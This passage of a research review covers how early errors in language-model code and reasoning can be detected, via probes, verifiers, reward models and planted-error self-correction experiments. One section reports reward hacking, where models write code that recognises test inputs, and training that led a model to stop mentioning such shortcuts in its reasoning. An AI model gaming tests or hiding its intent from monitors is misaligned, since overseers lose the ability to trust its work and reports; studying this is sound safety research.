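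The first table column for code shows that errors are predictable from the first code token, not only near the end. A probe dedicated to that token in GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.860, compared with 0.721 for a probe used at random later positions. The random-position probe probably has a harder task because it must interpret activations from variable names, brackets and line breaks, rather than from one fixed position. Comparisons between prompts should therefore use equivalent positions, such as the first code token. Otherwise, a difference between the probes could be mistaken for a delay.

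### Failures caused by a single step

A verifier would be most useful when a promising attempt goes wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, examined this case on hard mathematics problems with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models in thinking mode. They sampled continuations from points along each failed chain of thought and sorted the failures by when the model could no longer reach a right answer. Some problems were too hard for the model from the start, some attempts remained recoverable to the end, and others stopped being recoverable at a single step.

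For the larger model, a probe trained on final outcomes missed 81 percent of the attempts ruined by one step, even at the end of the attempt, and 47 percent of those that stayed recoverable. A miss means the probe gave the attempt at least an even chance of being right. The probe missed about the same share of problems that were beyond the model as of attempts ruined by one step. That is surprising if probes mainly recognise hard problems, although this dataset contained few easy problems for comparison.

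A probe with a different design, trained partly on estimates of recoverability, reversed the pattern. When a single step ruined one attempt and another stayed recoverable, the original probe scored the ruined one higher 76 percent of the time, while the new probe did so 40 percent of the time. The right training might therefore make it easier to detect that an attempt has gone wrong. Finding the step that ruined it was harder still. At both model sizes, no single probe located that step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the chain's length alone.

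### What "no delay" would mean

The studies differ in whether the model wrote code, whether it reasoned first, and whether anyone compared attempts at the same problem.

| Study | Task | Reasoning first | Where the probe read | Same-problem test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cicco | Code | No | End of the prompt | No |
| Klassert | Code | Depends on the model | Several points in the response | No |
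| Afzal and colleagues | Mathematics | Yes | From the prompt to the end | No |
| David | Mathematics | Yes | First 4 to 512 tokens | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, logic | Yes | Up to each intermediate answer | No |
| Bulut | Mathematics | Yes | First 4 to 512 tokens | Yes |
| Kirin | Logic | Yes | First 48 tokens | Yes |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Mathematics | Yes | Throughout the reasoning | No |

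None of these studies trained probes on code that the same model wrote both with and without reasoning. Afzal and colleagues recorded which problems their models could solve without a chain of thought, but trained probes only on the responses that included one.

If the missing experiment showed that a probe at the end of the prompt predicted failure equally well under both prompts, reasoning would not delay that verifier on any measure of time. When the probe predicted failure, the user could stop before the model generated any reasoning or code, then send the task to a stronger model or decline to attempt it. Retrying with the same prompt would produce the same score, so the probe couldn't help choose between attempts. That requires a signal that differs between attempts, and these studies don't establish when such a signal appears in code.

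This result may not hold for a verifier that sees only text. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute its activations from the prompt and the tokens so far, so in principle the activations add no information to the text. But a text-only verifier has to predict from the wording how this particular model will do, and some verifiers do this better than others. Afzal and colleagues used BERT, a small, older language model, as their text baseline. Before the response began, BERT predicted whether Llama would solve Olympiad problems with 69.1 percent accuracy, compared with 76.4 percent for the probe. Subhnil and colleagues found a smaller gap with the larger Qwen3 model, where eleven simple text features gave an AUROC of 0.77 and the probe gave 0.81. In Kirin's logic experiment, a language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

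A strong verifier that reads text might therefore match a probe, but only if it has access to the reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning could still run a probe at every reasoning token, while a customer's verifier would have only the prompt until the code arrived. The reasoning could then delay error detection for the customer by its full length without delaying it for the provider.

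## Checking the written reasoning before there is code

Reasoning could also let a verifier detect errors earlier. If a model's written plan is to run the shortest jobs first, whatever their start times, a verifier that reads the plan could catch the mistake and stop the attempt before any code is written. In the worked example with invented numbers, stopping at a wrong plan saved 400 tokens with reasoning and 160 without. That example assumed that the verifier catches every flaw in the plan and that the program follows the plan. In practice, verifiers miss many flaws in the reasoning, and programs sometimes depart from it.

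### How often the reasoning and the program agree

*Are They All Good?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,023 programs and the reasoning that preceded them. Three reasoning models wrote the programs: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 Python functions from open-source projects (the CoderEval benchmark) and 111 requests for new features from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues. The study used tests to determine whether each program was correct and human annotators to judge the reasoning.

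| | Program passed | Program failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judged sound | 185 | 56 |
| Reasoning judged flawed | 25 | 757 |

The paper's summary reports that 11.9 percent of correct programs had flawed reasoning, which is 25 of the 210 programs that passed. This is the false-alarm rate for a verifier that reads only the prose and flags every flaw. The summary also reports that correct reasoning led to faulty code 18.5 percent of the time, but the paper's own counts give 56 of 241, or 23.2 percent. The 23.2 percent figure is the chance that code is faulty after such a verifier has approved its reasoning. The verifier would miss 56 of the 813 failures, or 6.9 percent.

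At face value, these counts are strong evidence that errors can be detected early. A verifier that spotted every flaw in the reasoning would catch 93 percent of the failures before the code began and wrongly flag 12 percent of correct programs. None of the early signals in the previous sections performs nearly as well.

The totals combine benchmarks and models with very different results. Sound reasoning preceded 2.4 percent of the failures on CoderEval but 13.8 percent of those on SWE-bench, where a new feature may require changes in several files. All 25 false alarms were on CoderEval. Gemini accounted for 18 of them, equal to 31 percent of its correct programs on that benchmark, while DeepSeek-R1 had none.

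The high failure rate also makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be with a better model. Four fifths of the programs failed, so 757 of the 782 alarms would be justified. If a model passed 80 percent of its tasks and the two error rates stayed the same, about a third of the alarms would be false.

### What the annotators knew

When the annotators looked for errors in the reasoning behind failed programs, they could see the reference solution and the test results, which an early verifier lacks. For example, one task was to write a function that checks whether a certain optimisation module is available, but the task description didn't name the module. The model's code used a placeholder name and failed. The annotators could tell exactly what was missing because the reference solution contains the name.

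Zhang and colleagues attribute 53.6 percent of the problems they found to gaps or ambiguities of this kind in the task, and 40.1 percent to the reasoning itself. A careful reader might notice that a task is ambiguous, but could not know which interpretation the tests require. In another example, a function must remove the path separator at the end of a string, but the task doesn't specify what to do with two separators in a row. Removing both is a reasonable plan, and is an error only because the tests require the function to remove one.

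Models that looked for flaws in the reasoning found far fewer than the annotators did. When each model worked alone on CoderEval, DeepSeek-R1 detected 8.8 percent, Gemini 2.3 percent and o1 0.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues also set up debates in which one model defended the reasoning, another attacked it and a third decided. The debates raised detection to between 29 and 44 percent. Each CoderEval percentage corresponds to a whole number out of that model's own failing programs, so each model working alone was probably reviewing its own reasoning. The figures the paper calls precision fit the same denominators, so they can't be the share of alarms that were justified. Without that share or a false-alarm rate, we can't tell how useful these verifiers would be.

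The 93 percent is therefore best read as the share of failures whose reasoning looks flawed in hindsight. A verifier could probably have detected a much smaller share before the code was written.

### Scoring a thought by the code it leads to

A trained scorer might do better than a model that simply receives instructions to look for flaws. Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *CodePRM*, built a process reward model for the reasoning that precedes code. They needed a label for each step of reasoning, which they call a thought, and obtained it from tests instead of annotators. A generator proposes a first thought, branches into several possible next thoughts, and writes programs from various points in the resulting tree. The label of a thought *s* is the average share of hidden tests passed by all the programs that descend from it:

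label(s) = (1/|R_s|) · Σ pass rate(c), summed over every program c in R_s

Here R_s is the set of those programs. In the paper's illustration, a thought leads to six programs with pass rates of 0.96, 0.86, 1.00, 0.52, 0.00 and 0.10, so its label is 0.57. A later thought that leads only to the last three has a label of 0.21, which marks that branch as the worse one.

The label resembles recoverability, but it gives partial credit. If every program that follows from a thought passes nine tests out of ten, the label is 0.9 even though all the programs are wrong. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because such a thought is probably close to a good one, but it could be a drawback for a verifier that has to predict failure.

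The researchers trained the scorer, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on 600 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and contest problems. It then chose among up to 16 candidate solutions to each test problem. A conventional process reward model, which read only the problem and the thoughts, did about as well as picking at random. The full version, which also read the code and the test feedback, did clearly better.

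All the candidates answered the same problem, so detecting that a problem was hard could not help a scorer. The result therefore resembles Bulut's finding for probes in mathematics. It is the most direct evidence here against the idea that a verifier can identify a bad plan from the prose.

This result is not conclusive. The scorer without feedback was also trained on yes-or-no labels instead of pass rates, so the two versions differed in more than one way. The labels probably weren't decisive, because both kinds led to a similar share of solved problems when feedback was available. General-purpose models without this training also judged thoughts better when given the code and feedback. But the feedback includes results on the problem's public tests, so a scorer could do well by favouring programs that had passed them, without judging the thoughts themselves any better. A 7-billion-parameter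 model trained on 600 problems is also weak at evaluating written reasoning by current standards.

The successful version can help find the thought behind a failure, but it can't flag that thought before the code exists because it needs a finished program and its test results.

### Putting the plan inside the program

Another approach moves the plan into the code. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) prompts the model to write the main function first and the helper functions afterwards. Each function opens with a comment, and the main function's comment has to explain the choice of algorithm. In one example, the model chooses Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard way to find shortest paths) in the main function, then implements it and builds the graph in the next two functions. The process reward model treats each function as a step, so a wrong choice of algorithm should be visible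 in the first step.

The method labels each unfinished program with its recoverability, which it estimates from sampled completions. This estimate is noisy when there are few completions, so the method adjusts the labels until a scorer trained on them predicts the test results of finished programs more accurately.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote four candidates for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems. Picking the candidate with the highest average score over its functions solved 80.9 percent of the problems. A scorer that rated whole programs solved 79.4 percent, or two fewer problems, and using no selection solved 77.1 percent.

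*FunPRM*, a follow-up by the same group (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), gives slightly better evidence. On a larger set of 454 problems, with four other models writing the code, scoring by function beat scoring whole programs by a small margin for every model, between 0.9 and 2.7 percentage points. On the original 131 problems, leaving out the prompt for functions reduced the number solved by only one.

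Both papers judge a scorer by the finished program it selects, so their results don't show whether the first function's score could reveal most failures or whether almost all of them can be detected only after later functions are scored. *FunPRM* also found that o4-mini solved some hard problems with a single function, and those solutions have no score before the final one.

This format would still be worth testing for detecting errors early. A reader sees the plan in the opening comment within the first tokens of the program, and a compiler can start soon afterwards instead of waiting for a long passage of prose to end. The benefit would be limited for o4-mini, because it does hidden reasoning before it writes the first function.

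### Wrong plans with nothing false in them

Some mistakes are easy to find in prose because a sentence is false on its own, whatever the rest of the reasoning says. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured how common these are in the reasoning of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on grade-school mathematics. A program extracted and checked every equation the model wrote. Only 32.9 percent of the wrong solutions contained a false equation.

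One problem describes ducks that lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, earning 18 dollars a day. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but there is no reason to multiply 16 by 3.

Hegde also trained a detector on whether a solution's equations were valid, how well it used the numbers in the question, and how it was worded. The detector had an AUROC of 0.741, but it was less likely to flag solutions that correctly carried out a wrong plan (12 percent) than correct solutions (18.3 percent).

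Running the plan exposed more of these errors. The method turned the model's equations into a small program, changed one number in the question, and compared the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. In one case, when the price of an egg rose to 5 dollars, the program returned 205 dollars and the model answered 450. The two answers differed for 81 percent of the wrong plans and misread questions that the method could test, but also for 45.5 percent of the correct solutions. Many of these false alarms arose because the model got the changed question wrong, so a stronger model would probably cause fewer. Like the extraction of draft programs by Bhat and colleagues, the method turns reasoning into something a computer can run.

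The 32.9 percent figure is unlikely to carry over to code written by current models, because they make fewer arithmetic slips and a plan for a program may contain no equations. The difficulty with wrong plans should carry over better, as the earlier example of a greedy algorithm suggests.

### How well models find errors in long reasoning

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on reasoning that includes programming. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, contains 1,236 long chains of thought from early reasoning models, 373 of them for programming tasks. The chains average 4,418 tokens, divided into 16 sections, and human annotators marked the sections that contain errors.

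The researchers asked language models to list the faulty sections and also tested existing process reward models. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of faulty sections found with the share of flagged sections that are faulty, and has a maximum of 100. On programming, the best language model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 43.1, and the best process reward model scored 23.8. That reward model was trained on mathematics, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

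Across all subjects, GPT-4 Turbo found 57 percent of the faulty sections, but only 37 percent of the sections it flagged were faulty. A system that stopped the model at the first flagged section would often stop it in the wrong place. Many of those attempts might still be worth stopping, since He and colleagues chose chains likely to contain errors. But a verifier with this record could not be trusted to stop only bad attempts in a more ordinary mix of chains.

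Most of the models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, scored 36 on calculation and 23 on strategy. This is a problem for early detection, because written reasoning is supposed to expose a wrong strategy before the code begins. Missing a calculation error matters less, since a test might catch its consequences later.

The language models also did much worse on chains of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on chains of 1,000 to 3,000. This may be because harder problems have longer chains. If length itself is the cause, longer reasoning gives a verifier more to check and also makes it worse at checking. The process reward models performed poorly at every length, but they did not get worse as length increased, because they score the sections one after another.

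These results date from early 2025. Today's models would surely score higher, but it is hard to guess how much higher on errors of strategy in code. He et al. also had the language models read each chain as a whole, so even a better score would not show how early in the reasoning a verifier could detect an error.

### Contradictions are easier to see than omissions

A plan can also fail because it leaves out a step. One CoderEval task requires a function to write a file and create any missing folders. The model's reasoning lists steps for checking whether the file exists, opening it, writing to it and setting its permissions, but never mentions the folders. Each listed step is correct, so a reader has to notice that the step for creating folders is missing.

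Omissions of this kind seem to be common. In *Are They All Good?*, 59.7 percent of the flaws that originated in the reasoning were failures to cover implicit requirements, such as boundary cases and error handling, and 35.8 percent were conflicts with explicit requirements.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured how well people and models notice different flaws. They planted errors in explanations of moral judgements about scenes with images, a subject very different from programming. Each of 800 people saw one explanation and was asked whether its reasoning contained an error. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task.

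| Planted flaw | Flagged by people | Flagged by models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | Varied by model and prompt |
| Omission | 39.4% | 30–68% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 70–94% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 50–88% |

A reader can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, but an omission only by working out what should have been there. People also flagged explanations in a hedged tone more often than those in a confident tone (50.4 versus 40.5 percent).

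The prompt made a large difference to how many omissions the models detected. In a separate comparison, models given a generic question detected 31 percent of omissions and wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean explanations. With a prompt that described the possible types of error, they detected 79 percent with the same rate of false alarms. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, they detected 90 percent but wrongly flagged half of the clean explanations.

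A verifier for code may have an easier task than these readers, because a programming task often lists its requirements and the verifier can check the plan against the list. That would help with the missing folders, but less with an unstated boundary case, such as an empty input, which the verifier would have to identify without the list.

A verifier can detect a contradiction as soon as the second statement appears, but it can't detect an omission until the model has finished planning, because the model might still mention the missing step, such as handling an empty input. Even if the finished plan omits that step, the model may include it in the code, so a verifier that objects to every incomplete plan would raise many false alarms. A verifier that waits for the code loses the advantage of reading the reasoning.

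### When the verifier shares the mistake

A verifier may also miss an error because it starts from the same false premise as the model that wrote the program. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a misleading sentence to programming tasks, such as a claim that a list is already sorted. The hidden tests stayed the same and included cases where that sentence was false. Five models each wrote 64 programs per task, and a verifier given the same altered task wrote tests to choose among the programs.

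The false premise carried over into the verifier's tests. The share of tests with inputs that could show it was false fell by 9.6 percentage points for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, 12.9 points for one with 14 billion and 18.9 points for one with 32 billion. Adding a true but irrelevant sentence had little effect, so the added text alone did not cause the drop.

In one task, the selected program found the first even number in a list and assumed that every number after it was even too. The verifier's tests contained no list that mixed odd and even numbers after that point, so the program scored well. One of the other 63 programs correctly checked every number, but the verifier passed over it. With the 32-billion-parameter model on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, the false premise raised the share of tasks on which the verifier passed over a correct program from 4.7 to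 12.0 percent.

When the researchers removed the premise from only the verifier's prompt and kept the programs the same, such mistakes became less frequent for all three verifiers tested. Using a separate reviewer that checked programs for robustness without relying on the premise raised the share of tasks solved by the 7-billion-parameter model from 77.0 to 81.8 percent. Having the original verifier write more tests raised it only to 78.0 percent.

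The experiment is a little unfair as a test, because a programmer told that a list is sorted would normally be right to rely on it. The premise also came from the task, not from the model's own reasoning. Still, the result suggests a risk in letting a verifier read that reasoning. If the model misreads a correct task and writes "since the list is sorted", a verifier may accept this and judge the rest of the plan by it. Or it may compare the sentence with the task and catch the mistake hundreds of tokens before the code. A cautious design would have the verifier write its tests or list the requirements from the task alone before reading the reasoning.

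### When the reasoning stops mentioning what the model does

The errors discussed so far are honest mistakes, which a model has no reason to leave out of its reasoning. Reward hacking, by contrast, is when a model earns its reward through a shortcut that doesn't do what the developer wanted, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If the model states this intention in its reasoning, a verifier can flag it before the code begins.

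Google found that training that puts direct pressure on a model's written reasoning can make the model less likely to mention its shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates this effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.

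If a verifier read only the reasoning and caught every shortcut the model mentioned, its detection rate would have fallen from 88.8 to 63.6 percent. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to how many shortcuts the model took, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled, growing faster than their share of the total, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10 percent. Telltale words fell by 61 percent, so a verifier that searches for them would have lost more than one that understands the text.

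When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

A verifier that reads reasoning puts no pressure on the model to write differently if developers use it only to stop bad attempts after training. But if its verdicts also serve as a training reward, the model can improve its score by planning better or by leaving out the sentence that reveals a shortcut. If the model leaves out the sentence, the shortcut is still in the program and can't be caught until a verifier checks the code.

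## Experiments that plant errors in a model's reasoning

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether language models can correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback and often change right answers to wrong ones. In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models fail mainly at locating mistakes and can fix a mistake once shown where it is.

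The second result is evidence against the claim that models catch errors in their reasoning but cannot fix them. Models have also become much better at locating errors since then. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports newer results on Tyen and colleagues' test, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution to one of five kinds of puzzle. GPT-4 scored between 17 and 62 percent, depending on the puzzle, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored between 64 and 92 percent.

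A flaw detected early in a model's reasoning is a good reason to stop the model only if it would not have corrected the flaw itself.

### How the experiments work

Researchers can test how a model handles mistakes by planting one in its reasoning. They change a step in a partial solution so that it reads, say, 3 + 4 = 6, then give the model the altered text as the start of its own response and let it continue. They record whether the model detects the error, whether its response mentions it, and whether it reaches the right answer. A response may identify the mistake and then repeat it, or reach the right answer without mentioning it. Most companies that sell closed models don't let customers write the start of a response, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open-weight models.

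Researchers who plant an error know exactly where it is. They can also choose problems that the model is able to solve, so that a failure to correct the error isn't just due to a lack of knowledge. In effect, they measure how well the model can recover from a prefix that they wrote.

The drawback is that the model might hardly ever write that prefix on its own. A planted error can look out of place, which makes it easier to notice. It is usually a local slip, whereas many natural errors are wrong plans. Natural errors also tend to occur on problems the model finds hard. A model that has misread a task will probably misread it again when it checks its work, but it has no similar tendency to accept a planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6.

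### The same error from the user or from the model

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared how models treat an error of their own with how they treat the same error from someone else. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer is 3. One version puts the wrong answer in the user's message, and the other puts it at the start of the model's response. The text is otherwise identical. Tsui defines the model's blind spot as

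blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model ends with the right answer. The revised version of the paper, from 2026, covers 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, including four Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's response | Same, followed by "Wait" |
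|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The average blind spot was 64.5 percent, which is a relative gap, not the share of errors that the models missed. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout corrected 98 percent of the errors in its own response, while Qwen3-14B corrected fewer than 1 percent.

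Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct most of these errors but did not use it unprompted. Tsui attributes this to training data. The typical example in ordinary instruction datasets contains no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contains 30 to 170.

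A fine-tuning experiment supports this explanation. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot shrank by 76 percent. On school mathematics, the share of errors the model corrected in its own response rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. Its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent on the same problems, which accounts for part of the reduction because the blind spot is measured as a ratio of the two rates.

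Tsui also got the model to correct more errors by changing its activations. The method takes the average difference between the activations for the two versions of an error and shifts the model towards the "user's error" state. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 19 to 61 percent. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so "Wait" seems to work in some other way.

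Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one. The clearest comparison comes from Qwen3-32B, which recovered from 4.5 percent of the errors in its own response with thinking off and 89.4 percent with thinking on, averaged over the three sets of problems. A verifier that stopped the model at each planted error would therefore be right about 96 percent of the time with thinking off but only about 11 percent with thinking on, even though the errors are the same.

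Natural errors gave a very different result. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8 percent of cases, depending on the model and the source of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B had corrected 89.5 percent of the planted school mathematics errors when they came from the user, but corrected only 6.4 percent of its own natural errors, or 12.5 percent when the hardest competition problems were excluded. The main obstacle may well be that the models lack the knowledge to correct these errors. However, the sample excludes every error that a model caught while writing, so it understates how often models correct themselves.

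### Recovery from altered reasoning

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion from a similar experiment. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the first model finished the solution. In a second test, all the models continued from altered openings by a different model. These are some of the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

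| Model | No alteration | Own opening, altered | Another model's opening, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

The six models other than R1 lost an average of 61.6 percentage points when they continued from their own altered openings, though Silver and colleagues call the self-correction robust. These numbers don't really contradict Tsui's. Silver and colleagues were arguing against the view that ordinary models can't correct themselves at all, which makes a recovery rate of 43 percent impressive. The same rate would be poor in Tsui's comparison, which measured models against what they could do when the error was someone else's.

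The designs also differ in ways that should favour recovery in Silver and colleagues' experiment. They planted the error early, so the model still had most of the solution to write. In Tsui's trivial questions, the planted text is already a complete answer, so the model can stop there. LLaMA 3.3 70B recovered from 27.5 percent of the errors in its own response on Tsui's school mathematics problems, compared with 43.1 percent in Silver and colleagues' experiment, though the errors differed.

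Von Recum and colleagues found much higher recovery in nine open reasoning models. They cut each chain of thought at five points, between 10 and 90 percent of its length, and altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step written by another model. After most alterations, a majority of the model's eight continuations reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent accuracy even after up to five wrong steps with reasoning in between. However, the test used only problems that all nine models had solved before. Von Recum and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues in which reasoning models struggled to recover from a misleading opening.

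In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested 13 models on mathematical reasoning with five kinds of planted flaw, including skipped steps. Larger models resisted many of the flaws but not all.

In the reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues studied, expressions of doubt such as "let me check" became much more frequent straight after an alteration and returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. Recovering from a wrong step still lengthened the chain of thought by 9 to 32 percent in eight of the nine models, not counting the planted text. If the same held for code, a compiler would receive the program that much later, even though the model had reacted to the error almost at once.

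Paraphrasing the reasoning reduced accuracy more consistently than any other alteration, even though it introduced no error. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from 15 percent to about 7 percent, and the models continued in the more confident style. Style may also explain why QwQ did so much worse with another model's opening in Silver and colleagues' experiment. Planting an error in unfamiliar prose may therefore change how readily the model checks its reasoning, as well as the information it reasons from.

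### Noticing an error and repeating it

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a model can notice an error and still fail to fix it. To teach self-correction, the researchers fine-tuned three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The researchers trained the models to write the sentence and the correction, but not the error.

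The training raised accuracy only slightly, by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication and about 10 on Sudoku for two of the models, and it did not raise Sudoku accuracy for the third.

Wu and colleagues cut solutions off just after the first error and let the trained models continue. Some of the errors were synthetic, and others were natural errors made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. On multiplication, the Qwen model recognised all of the synthetic errors and corrected 99 percent. It recognised 78 percent of the natural errors but corrected only 40 percent. In most other cases, recognition itself was much lower for natural errors. On Sudoku, for example, the Qwen model recognised 94 percent of synthetic errors but only 8 percent of natural ones.

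After recognising a natural error, the Qwen model sometimes wrote the same wrong step again, but the paper is inconsistent about how often. In its results section, repeats make up 25 percent of the cases in which the model failed to correct an error, which would be about 15 in every 100 natural errors. But according to its discussion, the model almost always repeats the step when it recognises an error without correcting it, which would be closer to 38 in 100.

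The synthetic multiplication errors closely resembled the natural ones. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 synthetic errors for each of 100 natural errors, and at least one draw exactly matched the natural error for more than 95 percent of them. Even so, learning to correct one kind did not transfer well to the other. A natural error occurs in a context where the model is inclined to make it, and the model is still inclined to make it when it tries again. This is a serious problem for experiments that plant errors, because even a realistic planted error may be much easier for the model to correct than one of its own.

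Larger models show a similar gap between detecting and correcting natural errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) asked three models to judge and then correct their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 judged 82 percent of these solutions wrong but corrected only 27 percent. Claude 3 Haiku judged 10 percent wrong and corrected 29 percent, so it often fixed solutions it had not flagged. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so GPT-3.5 might have scored well just by answering "incorrect" most of the time.

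Li also gave the models their own guesses about where the error was. This roughly halved the correction rates of both GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. Tyen and colleagues had found that giving models the true location helps, so the guesses were probably often wrong.

### Corrections that never appear in the reasoning

A model can also recover without giving a reader any sign of it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted an arithmetic error at the start of a model's reasoning and compared the conclusion of that reasoning with the final answer. In one example, the planted sum 3 + 4 = 6 led a model to conclude in its reasoning that the result was $20, but it then gave the correct final answer of $18.

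On GSM8K, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs) silently corrected the planted error in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected it openly in 42.7 percent of cases and silently in 20.1 percent.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers or ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. The silent recoveries persisted on newly written problems, and when the researchers hid the question, leaving the model only the faulty reasoning to work from.

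They computed a direction they call the critique vector from the difference in activations between silent recoveries and ordinary correct answers. Shifting activations along this direction raised the models' accuracy at finding errors in other solutions by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark. On the problems with planted errors, the same shift raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and the opposite shift lowered it to just above 50 percent.

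Because of silent recovery, a verifier that reads all of the reasoning can correctly find an error that the model never retracted and still raise a false alarm. But silent recovery was rare without planted errors. Judging from Phan and colleagues' figures for ordinary GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, the final answer was right in only 0 to 11 percent of cases where the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion. An uncorrected wrong conclusion is therefore strong evidence of failure if the error arose naturally, much stronger than if a researcher planted it.

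### Dividing the reasoning into steps

If locating the error is the hard part, the format of the reasoning may matter. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, using naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. Their method, Thought-ICS, has the model write one complete step at a time, with a marker after each. When the final answer is wrong, the system tells the model and asks it to identify the first faulty step, then deletes that step and everything after it. The model continues from what remains. For comparison, eight models also did this with ordinary chains of thought, where they had to quote the faulty passage.

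With separate steps, the remaining text was free of errors in 60 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 45 percent with ordinary reasoning. The models were two to four times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free prefix as from one with a mistake.

A guess that falls before the true error also leaves an error-free prefix, so a model could score well on this measure by always guessing the first step. The larger models' guesses instead centred on the reference location. That location is uncertain because it comes from three other language models, which all chose the same step in only 51 percent of cases.

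The results so far depend on someone telling the model that its answer is wrong. When the models had to judge their answers themselves, they changed 10.9 percent of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2 percent of their wrong ones. A model that starts with 70 right answers out of 100 would lose about eight and gain about two. Samanta and colleagues obtained a small net gain by returning to the original answer whenever the model could not find the error it had reported or ran out of attempts.

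A numbered plan might similarly help a model or an outside verifier locate a flaw before the code begins. This experiment doesn't show that a plan would reveal the flaw earlier, because the models looked for errors only after finishing the solution.

### How far the results carry over to code

The experiments described so far used mathematics, science questions, logic and other puzzles, not programming. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) planted errors in code, though the models wrote no reasoning first. They took the opening lines of correct Python functions, reversed one operator, such as changing a plus to a minus, and had models complete the functions. CodeGen-2B, a small model from that period, passed the tests 54.9 percent of the time with the correct opening and 3.1 percent with the altered one. With no opening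 code it passed 9.3 percent of the time, so it would have done better to ignore the faulty lines.

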